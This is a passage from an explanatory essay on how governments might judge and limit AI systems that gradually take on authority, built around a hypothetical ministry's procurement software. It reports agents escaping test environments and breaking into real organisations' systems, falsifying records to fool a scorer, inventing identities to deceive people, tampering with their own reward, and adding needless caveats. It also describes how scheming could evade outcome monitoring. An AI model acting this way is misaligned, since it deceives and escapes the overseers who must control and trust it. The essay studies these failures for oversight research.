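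Ball rejects the consensus partly because its adherents have overestimated the speed of change. Ball argued that, five or ten years ago, they would have expected systems as capable as today's to cause far more joblessness than they have. That is a fair criticism of their forecasts, but it applies less to the theories of Christiano and Critch, in which people prosper for years before they lose control. Ball also conceded that "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window" if autonomous AI companies start to beat human competitors, which is almost exactly how Critch's scenario begins.

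The argument became a public dispute between companies on 25 November. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reported that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But Mills noted that Amodei had also spoken of many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman had publicly opposed handover, without naming Anthropic.

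Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. He said Mills' report blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

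The report and the denial can both be accurate, since the report is largely about employees' opinions and the denial is about Amodei's. Mowshowitz considers the Axios framing uncharitable, because everyone who uses a coding agent lets it make some decisions, and he finds the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. Williams doesn't believe the denial. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, which is hard to classify as a task. He offered this as one possibility, though, and suggested that the systems could derive their judgements from human values.

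None of these statements is a forecast. The companies are competitors, and Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". According to Mills, some AI leaders also worry that talk of handover feeds a public backlash, so they have a reason to reject the idea publicly, whatever they expect to happen. Altman has called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", but his company already delegates most of its research effort to agents.

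Mowshowitz makes the more worrying criticism that the companies have no workable alternative. He argues that most of their leaders know handover is deeply unpopular, but that every plan he knows of either leads to handover or is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. If he is right, the leaders' sincerity matters less, because competition could push them into a handover they oppose.

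### When a task becomes government

Amodei's distinction works well for clear cases, such as designing a drug (a task) and setting the health budget (government). The ministry's system moved from tasks to government without any step that looked like a handover. It started by ranking bids, which is a task, and then awarded small contracts under fixed rules, which is arguably still a task. By the time it was writing the rules and setting the standards for suppliers, it was helping to decide what the public got for its money.

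A programmer who uses Claude Code chooses the goal and can throw the result away. By the fifth year, the ministry's procurement system was turning its goal into rules on its own, and those rules bound suppliers and drivers who had never agreed to use it. Automatic approval in Claude Code is therefore good evidence about the ministry's first year but rather weak evidence about its fifth.

Public opposition might stop a government from announcing a handover. It would be much less likely to stop a procurement office from raising the value of the contracts its software can award, because few voters would hear about it. Delegation also usually affects people other than those who delegate. If the software chooses a cheap contractor who repairs roads badly, for example, officials get credit for the lower price while drivers have to deal with the potholes. Even if most of the country favors human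 control, that has no effect on the office's decision unless someone turns it into a binding rule.

Public opposition, like strict limits on authority, also gives a misaligned system more reason to hide. The polls therefore support keeping deception detectors, even though the usage records suggest that people will hand over much authority without being deceived.

### Would people empower a system they knew was misaligned?

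Today's delegation is weak evidence on this question, because people who would never accept a misaligned system also use coding agents. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that people would knowingly empower one. If they would, you are 95% sure they would delegate as much as they do now, and if they wouldn't, you are 90% sure. (These numbers are invented.) After seeing the usage records, your estimate should be:

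(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21, or 21%

The records have moved the estimated probability that people would tolerate misalignment by only one percentage point. Learning what people do after they find a serious fault would be far more informative. Suppose you think people who would tolerate misalignment have a 60% chance of keeping all the system's permissions in place after finding such a fault, and people who wouldn't have a 20% chance. If they do keep them in place, the estimate rises from 20% to about 43%. Anthropic could look for such evidence in records it already has, for instance by checking whether users turn off automatic approval after Claude does something destructive.

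The AI companies come closest to a real example. They give their agents more and more work while admitting, as Pistillo and colleagues reported, that no company has adequately solved alignment. This shows they will accept an uncertain risk of misalignment, but they might still refuse a system they know to be misaligned. The users who regretted sending Claude's messages don't settle the matter either, because they recognised the problem only afterwards.

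But people can openly hand power to a misaligned system without knowingly choosing misalignment, as happened in the ministry. The evidence for this weaker condition is better, since Claude Code's users mostly corrected how the agent worked, and some people approved of advice they later wished they had ignored. This evidence still comes from one company's customers, and nobody has shown that a government would behave the same way.

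## Outcome statistics: judging AI by its results

A government that can't tell in advance whether an AI system is misaligned can still measure what happens when it uses the system. This approach, called outcome-based assessment, doesn't require knowing the system's goals, but people do have to decide beforehand which results would make them stop using it.

### Setting up the test before deployment

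Suppose the ministry had planned such an assessment before letting its system award contracts. It would have chosen an outcome that drivers care about, such as how rough a road is two years after its repair, and randomly picked 20 of its 100 districts to keep the old procedure for comparison. It would also have announced that officials would go back to awarding the contracts themselves if roads in the other 80 districts turned out more than 5% rougher. Then it would have started using the system and sent engineers from outside the procurement office to measure the roads.

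Without the comparison districts, officials could blame rougher roads on a hard winter. Without the trigger, they could decide after seeing the results that 5% was acceptable, since by then they would be used to the lower prices.

The engineers would get the same readings whether the system concealed its preference for patching, announced it or had none. But outcomes show only harm that has already begun. A scheming system could behave perfectly until nobody can stop it, so good results can't rule out scheming.

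### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a driverless taxi company, regularly compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
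| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human figures come from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary a lot within a city. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, since people don't report about 32% of them to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would fall from 82% to roughly three-quarters.

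Waymo did this analysis itself, so it chose the outcomes and the comparison, but it published its methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. US regulators also require the company to report every crash with an alleged injury. A separate study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury.

The 82% is an average over very different situations. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, and even an excellent driver can't always avoid being hit from behind.

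The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has since suspended driverless rides, and none of the cities gets much snow. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the figures don't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. A car that blocked an ambulance without touching anything would not affect the crash rate.

The comparison also pools all versions of Waymo's software. If a new version drove 5 million of the 271.3 million miles and crashed as often as a human driver, the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to about 81%. In June, Waymo (2026) had reported the same 82% reduction for more than 220 million miles. The matching figures are weak evidence that the newest software is equally good, because those earlier miles make up about four-fifths of the later total.

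Waymo uses a separate internal process to decide whether new software is safe enough. Its public comparison doesn't include a crash rate at which the company would take the cars off the road, so the comparison has no equivalent of the ministry's trigger.

### How long a clean record has to be

Crashes are common enough to count. Rarer failures are much harder to rule out. Suppose each decision has the same small chance p of going disastrously wrong, and that n decisions have all gone well. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

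(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 5,000 contracts without a disaster, the ministry could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.06%, or three in 5,000. To show that the rate is below one in a million, it would need about three million contracts without a disaster. If one ended in disaster, it would need about 4.7 million contracts in total.

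Waymo considers its mileage too small to test whether its cars reduce deaths. Even if its cars had driven all 271.3 million miles without a fatal crash, that would only rule out fatal crash rates above about one per 90 million miles.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which is doubtful when one system makes all the decisions. If a benefits agency's AI system decides 10,000 claims a day, then after 300 days it has made three million decisions without a failure, which seems enough for the one-in-a-million bound. But if the main danger is a faulty update that would make every decision wrong for a day, the agency has only 300 trials. The bound is then 1% per day, which would allow three or four bad days a year, with 10,000 wrong decisions on each.

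It also assumes that conditions stay the same, but they change if the system gains authority. A good record with small contracts is weak evidence of how the system will handle large ones, and even weaker evidence of how it will write the rules for them. Once the system writes the rules, its earlier decisions affect which suppliers survive to submit later bids. If every district adopts the system, there is also no comparison group.

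The most consequential decisions are the hardest to judge by results because they are the rarest. A government passes one budget a year, so a century of AI-written budgets without a disaster would only show that the risk is below about 3% a year. Nobody could run the three million trials needed to show that giving an AI control of a country has less than about a one-in-a-million chance of disaster.

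### What revealed the agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI developers and testers discovered that agents had taken unauthorised actions against real organisations during cybersecurity tests. These incidents show how outcome monitoring works when it is not well planned.

In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity when the two companies' security teams made contact. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible.

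OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its old test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to three organisations' real systems in six of 141,006 test runs. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic found all three in July. The two organisations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

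Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which is rare enough for a spot check to miss. An auditor who read 10,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 64% chance of seeing none of the six. The auditor would have had to read about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The UK's AISI caught its own case sooner. Three days after the behaviour began, its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped. Some of them reused material that earlier agents had left online, so the 122 runs weren't independent trials.

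Concealment played a different part in each case. Anthropic found no sign that its models had deliberately tried to escape or were pursuing goals of their own. The test instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, and the models mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise, though one carried on after recognising that its target was real. In the OpenAI case, agents falsified records to mislead the automated scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). An agent in AISI's test deceived people by inventing identities and editing its earlier activity to look harmless. A lie detector might have helped AISI but would probably have done little for Anthropic.

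Monitoring caught these incidents too late to prevent any of them, but early enough to limit the damage at Hugging Face and AISI. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from its case. Anthropic's review came months late. Until then, the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation records, after the tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor the company has since built that blocks suspicious actions before a model carries them out. AISI is also introducing real-time monitoring.

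These numbers don't give a failure rate for ordinary use, because the testers had switched off safeguards that normally protect the public. They also depend on what companies look for and choose to publish. Constantin (2026) reports in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that OpenAI disclosed two more escapes in August. Yet in September OpenAI's Dean Ball said the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Waymo has to report a crash in which someone alleges a minor injury. Without a similar duty for AI agents, outsiders can't judge them by their results as they can driverless cars.

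### Measuring human influence directly

Good roads and safe streets don't show whether people are still in charge. If human influence matters in itself, it has to be one of the outcomes measured.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure whether chatbots support human agency, defined as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through action. It tests 25 models on six behaviours, using 500 simulated user messages per behaviour. GPT-4.1 wrote the messages and helped to select them. Another model, o3, scored each reply out of ten, deducting points for each fault on a list.

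| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, above an ordinary benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Sends a passage that contains one false claim | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and says they will act on the answer | 39.2% |
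| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes that the model become, for example, a partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at leaving users' values alone. Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for maintaining social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. All 25 models are now old, so the scores are more useful as evidence that such behaviour can change sharply between versions than as a description of current systems.

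Human judges disagreed about what supports agency. When 468 people assessed 900 of the replies, individuals agreed only weakly with the average of the other judges (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). The o3 model agreed better with the human average, at 0.58. That makes the automated scores usable, but it doesn't settle whether a chatbot that refuses to act as a user's girlfriend is protecting the user or just being unhelpful.

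The benchmark also measures single replies, not what happens to people afterwards. In its first year, the ministry's system left every decision to officials and would presumably have scored well for deferring. It ended up in charge because the officials kept agreeing with it. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest randomised trials, for example in education, to find out what effects these behaviours have.

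Governments may be more interested in warning signs that they are losing control of AI. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for threats. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. Its six warning levels run from 0, when nobody has observed any indicator, to 5, when corrective measures no longer work and harm is widespread.

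Most of these indicators involve something hidden or forbidden. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control as an AI system diverging from its authorised constraints until people can no longer stop or undo the results. The ministry's system never diverged, because the minister authorised everything it did. Someone watching for the seven indicators might have rated the ministry at level 0 for five years, unless they counted the templates' drift towards patching as an unintended goal.

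RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* fits the ministry better. It sets out three ways for people to lose influence over decisions: fewer people have a say, AI systems gain a say, or AI systems determine which options reach the people who decide. All three happened at the ministry when officials retired, the system began awarding contracts, and its templates determined which bids could arrive. The model's end state is a single smallest group whose agreement settles every question, and the aim is to track how close an institution is to that state.

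Counting how much people use AI would be easier but much less informative. As *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, programmers who let AI write all their code aren't necessarily less powerful. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the research priorities of Kulveit and colleagues include finding out which uses help people and which displace them, and finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised. That paper also warns that people may not notice small losses of control until they have already ceded authority, and suggests following the same institutions over time.

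Job titles and signatures are also poor measures because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, people can keep formal authority after losing effective influence. They give more weight to whether people can shape objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements in practice. The ministry could have recorded how often a losing bidder's appeal changed the result, or how many days its staff needed to run a tender without the system. A steady rise in the number of days would have been a warning even while prices were falling.

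### Harms that are slow, irreversible or disputed

Roads take years to fall apart, and by then the ministry may be unable to go back. But an engineer can check the thickness of new asphalt within a week, and if thin asphalt reliably leads to potholes, the ministry doesn't have to wait for them. The ministry can also expand the system's authority more slowly than the harm develops. If bad repairs take two years to show and the system gets larger contracts every six months, the ministry will know very little about the quality of recent repairs each time it expands the contracts.

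Judging AI by its results doesn't work for harms that are both sudden and irreversible. A trigger for withdrawing the system is useless if the first failure does the harm, and by the 3/n rule, no clean record of reasonable length can establish that such a failure is very unlikely. People have to prevent these harms by restricting what the system may do.

Disputed harms need a different answer, because measurement can't settle whether cheap roads are better than smooth ones. The ministry could publish prices and road quality separately, so that voters can see what they are giving up, but choosing the trigger would still be a political decision. Assessing influence is political too because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, it depends on which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

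### Measures that stop working

When people reward an AI system for a result, it may find ways to improve the measurement without achieving the result. Christiano expected this to happen with easily measured goals in general, and AI developers have seen it on a small scale. When Anthropic trained a model with a reward intended to encourage honesty, the model earned the reward by adding too many disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic later deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward to get high scores. Anthropic's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree in the same cybersecurity simulations.

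Measures of human influence can also cause problems when used as targets. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) explores an AI system whose objective is to increase human power and share it fairly. Many of the system's incentives look desirable, but it could also have reason to manipulate people's beliefs and sometimes to refuse a pause. Sturgeon and colleagues likewise warn developers against treating the scores from their study as a target.

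The ministry can slow this down by keeping some measures out of the system's objective. It might train the system on price and punctuality but judge it by road surveys whose locations and methods change each year. This is only a partial solution, because if the ministry replaces every system that fails the surveys, it will eventually get one that passes them, and that system may not be good at building roads. The more varied the surveys are, the harder it is to pass them without building good roads.

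### Results reported by the system itself

Judging an AI system by its results is of little use if the system supplies those results. This risk is plausible, since OpenAI's agents tried to falsify the evidence their scorer relied on. Honest systems can cause the same problem by reporting only what someone asked them to measure.

Waymo's crash reports also come from the company being assessed, and partly from its cars' own sensors. They deserve more trust than a ministry's annual report because other people know about the same events. Someone who breaks a leg in a crash will probably tell a doctor, an insurer and perhaps a lawyer, and a regulator can investigate if Waymo's reports don't match those accounts. There is no such independent evidence about road quality unless somebody goes out to measure it.

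Independent measurement becomes harder when AI systems also inspect the roads, handle the insurance claims and compile the statistics. A check by another company's AI system is better than none, but both systems may miss the same problems, especially if they were trained on similar data.

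## Trials and clinical records: whether people keep the skill to take over

Proof that the roads are getting worse would help the ministry only if somebody there could still award contracts without the system. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this becomes less likely as automation improves. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may perform like a beginner when taking over. Operators also tend to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the work is hardest.

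After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep paying proper attention to a machine's display if almost nothing happens on it. Bainbridge also pointed out that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience.

*Ironies of Automation* is an argument about factories and cockpits, not an experiment. Researchers have since tested parts of the argument on pilots, doctors, programmers and schoolchildren.

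### Doing, judging and knowing the purpose

People who hand over a task can lose at least three abilities, and they may lose them at different speeds.

| Ability | Example at the ministry | Needed for oversight? | Needed for reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Running a tender from the specification to the signed contract | Not always | Yes |
| Judging whether the machine did it well | Seeing that a template favours patching over resurfacing | Yes | Yes |
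| Knowing what the task is for | Remembering that drivers need smooth roads, whatever the completion figures are | Yes | Yes |

An official could spot a bad template without being able to run a tender. But taking the work back requires enough people who can do it, and one official who remembers the old procedure can't award 5,000 contracts a year. The abilities to judge work and to do it are also connected, because people often learn to judge work by doing it themselves.

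### Pilots without their computers

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots had flown for almost 18,000 hours on average. Only two ever practised with the autopilot off and without the flight director, which shows pilots which control movements to make. The pilots could still read their instruments and handle the aircraft reasonably well.

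Navigation was much worse. Airline pilots normally navigate with a computer that follows a programmed route and shows the aircraft on a map. Without it, only one of the 16 pilots completed the arrival, the approach and the aborted landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged where to break off the landing, and three went below the minimum safe altitude. Nearly all could still operate the older radio equipment, but they made mistakes because they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

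Casner and colleagues also secretly introduced instrument faults and disabled the warnings for them. All 16 pilots noticed something was wrong with the altimeter, but only 11 compared it with another, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 followed the readings until the stall warning went off. Noticing a problem was evidently easier than working out its cause. Officials at the ministry might likewise sense that the roads were bad without being able to trace the problem to a tender template.

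Nobody had tested these pilots before they started using automation, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. Forgetting is still the most likely explanation for the navigation errors, since all 16 had trained thoroughly in the older method and none still practised it. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session also made more navigation errors. Following along with the computer may preserve the skill, or some pilots may be less attentive than others.

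### Endoscopists on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancers, so this share, called the adenoma detection rate, is a standard measure of skill. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the tool was introduced, it was on for some days and off for others. In examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the tool arrived and 22.4% during the three months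 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The drop in detection rates may reflect a change in the patients as well as a loss of skill among the doctors. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, suspects that differences between the two groups of patients remain after the statistical adjustments. Zhou notes that the study didn't record how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. The biggest drops came at the two centres with the highest initial rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

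Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, but some evidence supports their finding. The rate fell at all four centres. The later patients also included more men, who have more adenomas, so if anything the rate should have risen. In an interview with GI & Hepatology News, Budzyń and Romańczyk said that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior".

The results from examinations with AI make it more plausible that the patients had changed. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about eight percentage points. If neither doctors nor patients had changed, examinations with AI should have found adenomas in roughly 36% of patients. They found them in 25.3%, a lower rate than before the tool was introduced. Either the doctors had become worse even with AI's help, or the tool was less useful than usual, or the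 later patients had fewer adenomas.

A newer trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| Doctors | What counted as a detection | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
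|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | At least one adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | The same | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first and last phases. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a drop of about five percentage points.

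*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) also found no decline in unassisted examinations among 4,712 patients at a Japanese centre over three years. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary experience, which could hide a loss of skill.

The studies may all be right, because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had stopped looking as carefully but hadn't forgotten how. That would still be bad for patients on days without AI, but an institution could take the task back and expect its staff to recover. It would be less reassuring about people who had never learned the task.

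### People who learn with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The assistant could write complete, correct solutions to both tasks, but the group that had it was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

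The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen programmer from the group without AI would outscore one from the AI group about 70% of the time. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. Someone who supervises an AI programmer also has to find errors.

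Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Twelve participants relied on it to write or repair their code, in three patterns of use that each averaged below 40%. Another twelve asked it for explanations or asked only about concepts, and their three patterns each averaged 65% or more. Two people who had the AI write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

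A school experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decided who got which kind of help. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some Turkish high school pupils a standard chatbot for mathematics practice, others a version that offered hints without giving away the answer, and a third group no AI. According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, pupils with the standard chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% lower on a later test taken without AI. Pupils with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems, and the hints largely prevented the harm to their test scores.

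Newer trials mostly had similar results, with one exception. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which people did better with AI but 0.42 standard deviations worse when they later had to work without it. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions. In another trial, with 211 participants, access to AI instead raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were mainly among people who had used AI to explain concepts.

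So AI doesn't always make people learn less, but they probably do learn less when they have it do the work for them. The ministry's younger officials were in the worst position, because the system awarded the contracts and they had no reason to ask it anything. The trials lasted hours or weeks and studied people who were at least trying to do the task, so they may understate the effect of five years in an office where nobody tries to do it.

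### Judging a machine's work

Requiring a person to review automated decisions is useful only if that person can tell good decisions from bad ones. In medicine, this is hard even for people who still do the job every day. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies in which doctors became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Even doctors who had been trained in the strengths and weaknesses of AI still followed bad advice.

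People can also fail to use good advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed difficult cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with GPT-4 evidently overlooked or rejected many of its correct answers. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the gap between doctors and AI is probably larger today.

Bainbridge anticipated this difficulty. If a company installs a machine because the machine makes better decisions than people, people can't check those decisions by working out the answers themselves. They can only judge whether the results are acceptable, which requires knowing what the task is for.

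None of these studies tests whether people forget the purpose of a task, though this could be the most serious loss. A young official who has only seen the ministry's figures might believe that a good road is one finished on time without a lawsuit. The ministry could correct this by asking drivers, who would know better. Outsiders would be less help with a task such as setting a pension fund's reserves, because few of them know what reserves are adequate. Researchers could study the problem by asking new and long-serving staff to rate the same results without seeing the official scores.

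### Remedies

The best-tested remedy is a tool that explains or gives hints before it answers. The school experiment supports this directly, and the results from programmers also suggest that it helps. But in the school experiment, hints mainly prevented harm, and the pupils who got them ended up no better at mathematics than those who had no AI. Hints also help only people who are doing the task themselves, and someone in a hurry can get the answer from a different chatbot.

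Scheduled practice without AI is an older idea. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or at least train on simulators. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) found that practice and training significantly affected how well 57 pilots flew an approach and landing by hand. But the practice has to suit the skill. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better with the faulty instruments, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

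Practice may also fail to prevent a lapse in attention. After the tool arrived, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, far more practice than most employers would schedule. If their skill really declined, that much practice didn't prevent it. Employers can't count on people to practise honestly, either. In the first pilot for the programming experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The ministry would therefore have to switch its system off for the chosen tenders, not just ask officials to ignore it.

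Another remedy is for people to form their own judgement before they see the machine's. Sánchez favours this for doctors but found no evidence yet that it improves results for patients. It is worth trying, partly because it also measures skill. Suppose the ministry awards 5,000 contracts a year and officials rank the bids for 250 of them, about five a week, before seeing the system's ranking. If the officials' rankings predicted how the roads turned out less and less well, the ministry would know it was losing the ability to judge bids while there was still time to train people.

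None of the trials tests reserve staff, the people an institution keeps in case it has to take a task back. Bainbridge argues that people retain little of what they learn in a classroom if they never use it, so reserve staff would have to do real work. This needn't be expensive, since twelve officials who each ran ten tenders a year would handle 120 of the 5,000 contracts, or 2.4%. They couldn't replace the whole system immediately, but they could run the urgent tenders and teach others.

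Many institutions have an unplanned reserve of people who could take over from AI, because they still employ staff who learned the job before it arrived. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists for *When AI Meets Expertise* and found that those early in their careers relied on the AI most, while most of those late in their careers had stopped using it. Thirteen interviews are weak evidence, but if the pattern is typical, the doctors who depend least on AI will also be the first to retire.

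### Skills that people can afford to lose

Some skills aren't worth keeping. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, breast screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the work of reading scans by 44%. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, in which AI helped both skilled and less skilled doctors. It would be wrong to miss cancers just to keep doctors in practice. Shen and Tamkin left writing code out of their quiz, partly because remembering exact syntax matters less now that AI can supply it.

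AI can be worth using even if it makes doctors less skilled. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the share of a hospital's patients in whom doctors find adenomas from 30% to 38%, but doctors who have grown used to it find them in only 24% when it breaks down. If it breaks down on one day in 100, the average is still almost 38%.

If the hospital discovers a serious fault and has to stop using the AI altogether, the rate is 24% every day until the doctors recover their skill. If every hospital uses the same system, none of them can send patients elsewhere. Preserving skill therefore limits the harm from having to withdraw a system everywhere at once, whether the system was deceptive, openly pursued a bad goal or had a fault that nobody had noticed.

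Someone must also be able to check the system while it is in use, but checking requires fewer people and different skills than doing all the system's work. Most of the ministry's officials could safely forget how to score a bid, but the ministry would still need engineers who can tell a resurfaced road from a patched one, and a few officials who can tell from a template which of the two it will produce.

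The number of people who should also be able to do the whole job depends on how long the work can wait. Bainbridge drew a similar distinction between a plant that operators can shut down cheaply and an aircraft in flight. The ministry could postpone most resurfacing for six months while it retrained its staff, but it couldn't stop buying ambulances.

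## Rules and designs: limiting what AI is authorised to do

If an AI system is allowed to make fewer decisions, the ministry needs fewer people in reserve who can resume making those decisions. Limits on authority also work whatever the system's goals are, but only while people leave them in place, and the ministry's officials willingly removed theirs.

### Six ways to limit authority

In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a grant gives an AI system part of a user's own authority, subject to conditions. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation, which can either permit one sensitive action or enlarge the grant. An official in a hurry may not notice which one they are approving.

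The ministry could have limited its system's authority in at least six ways:

| What the limit covers | A limit the ministry could have set | What the ministry did |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Rank bids, but don't write tender templates | Asked the system to redesign the procedure |
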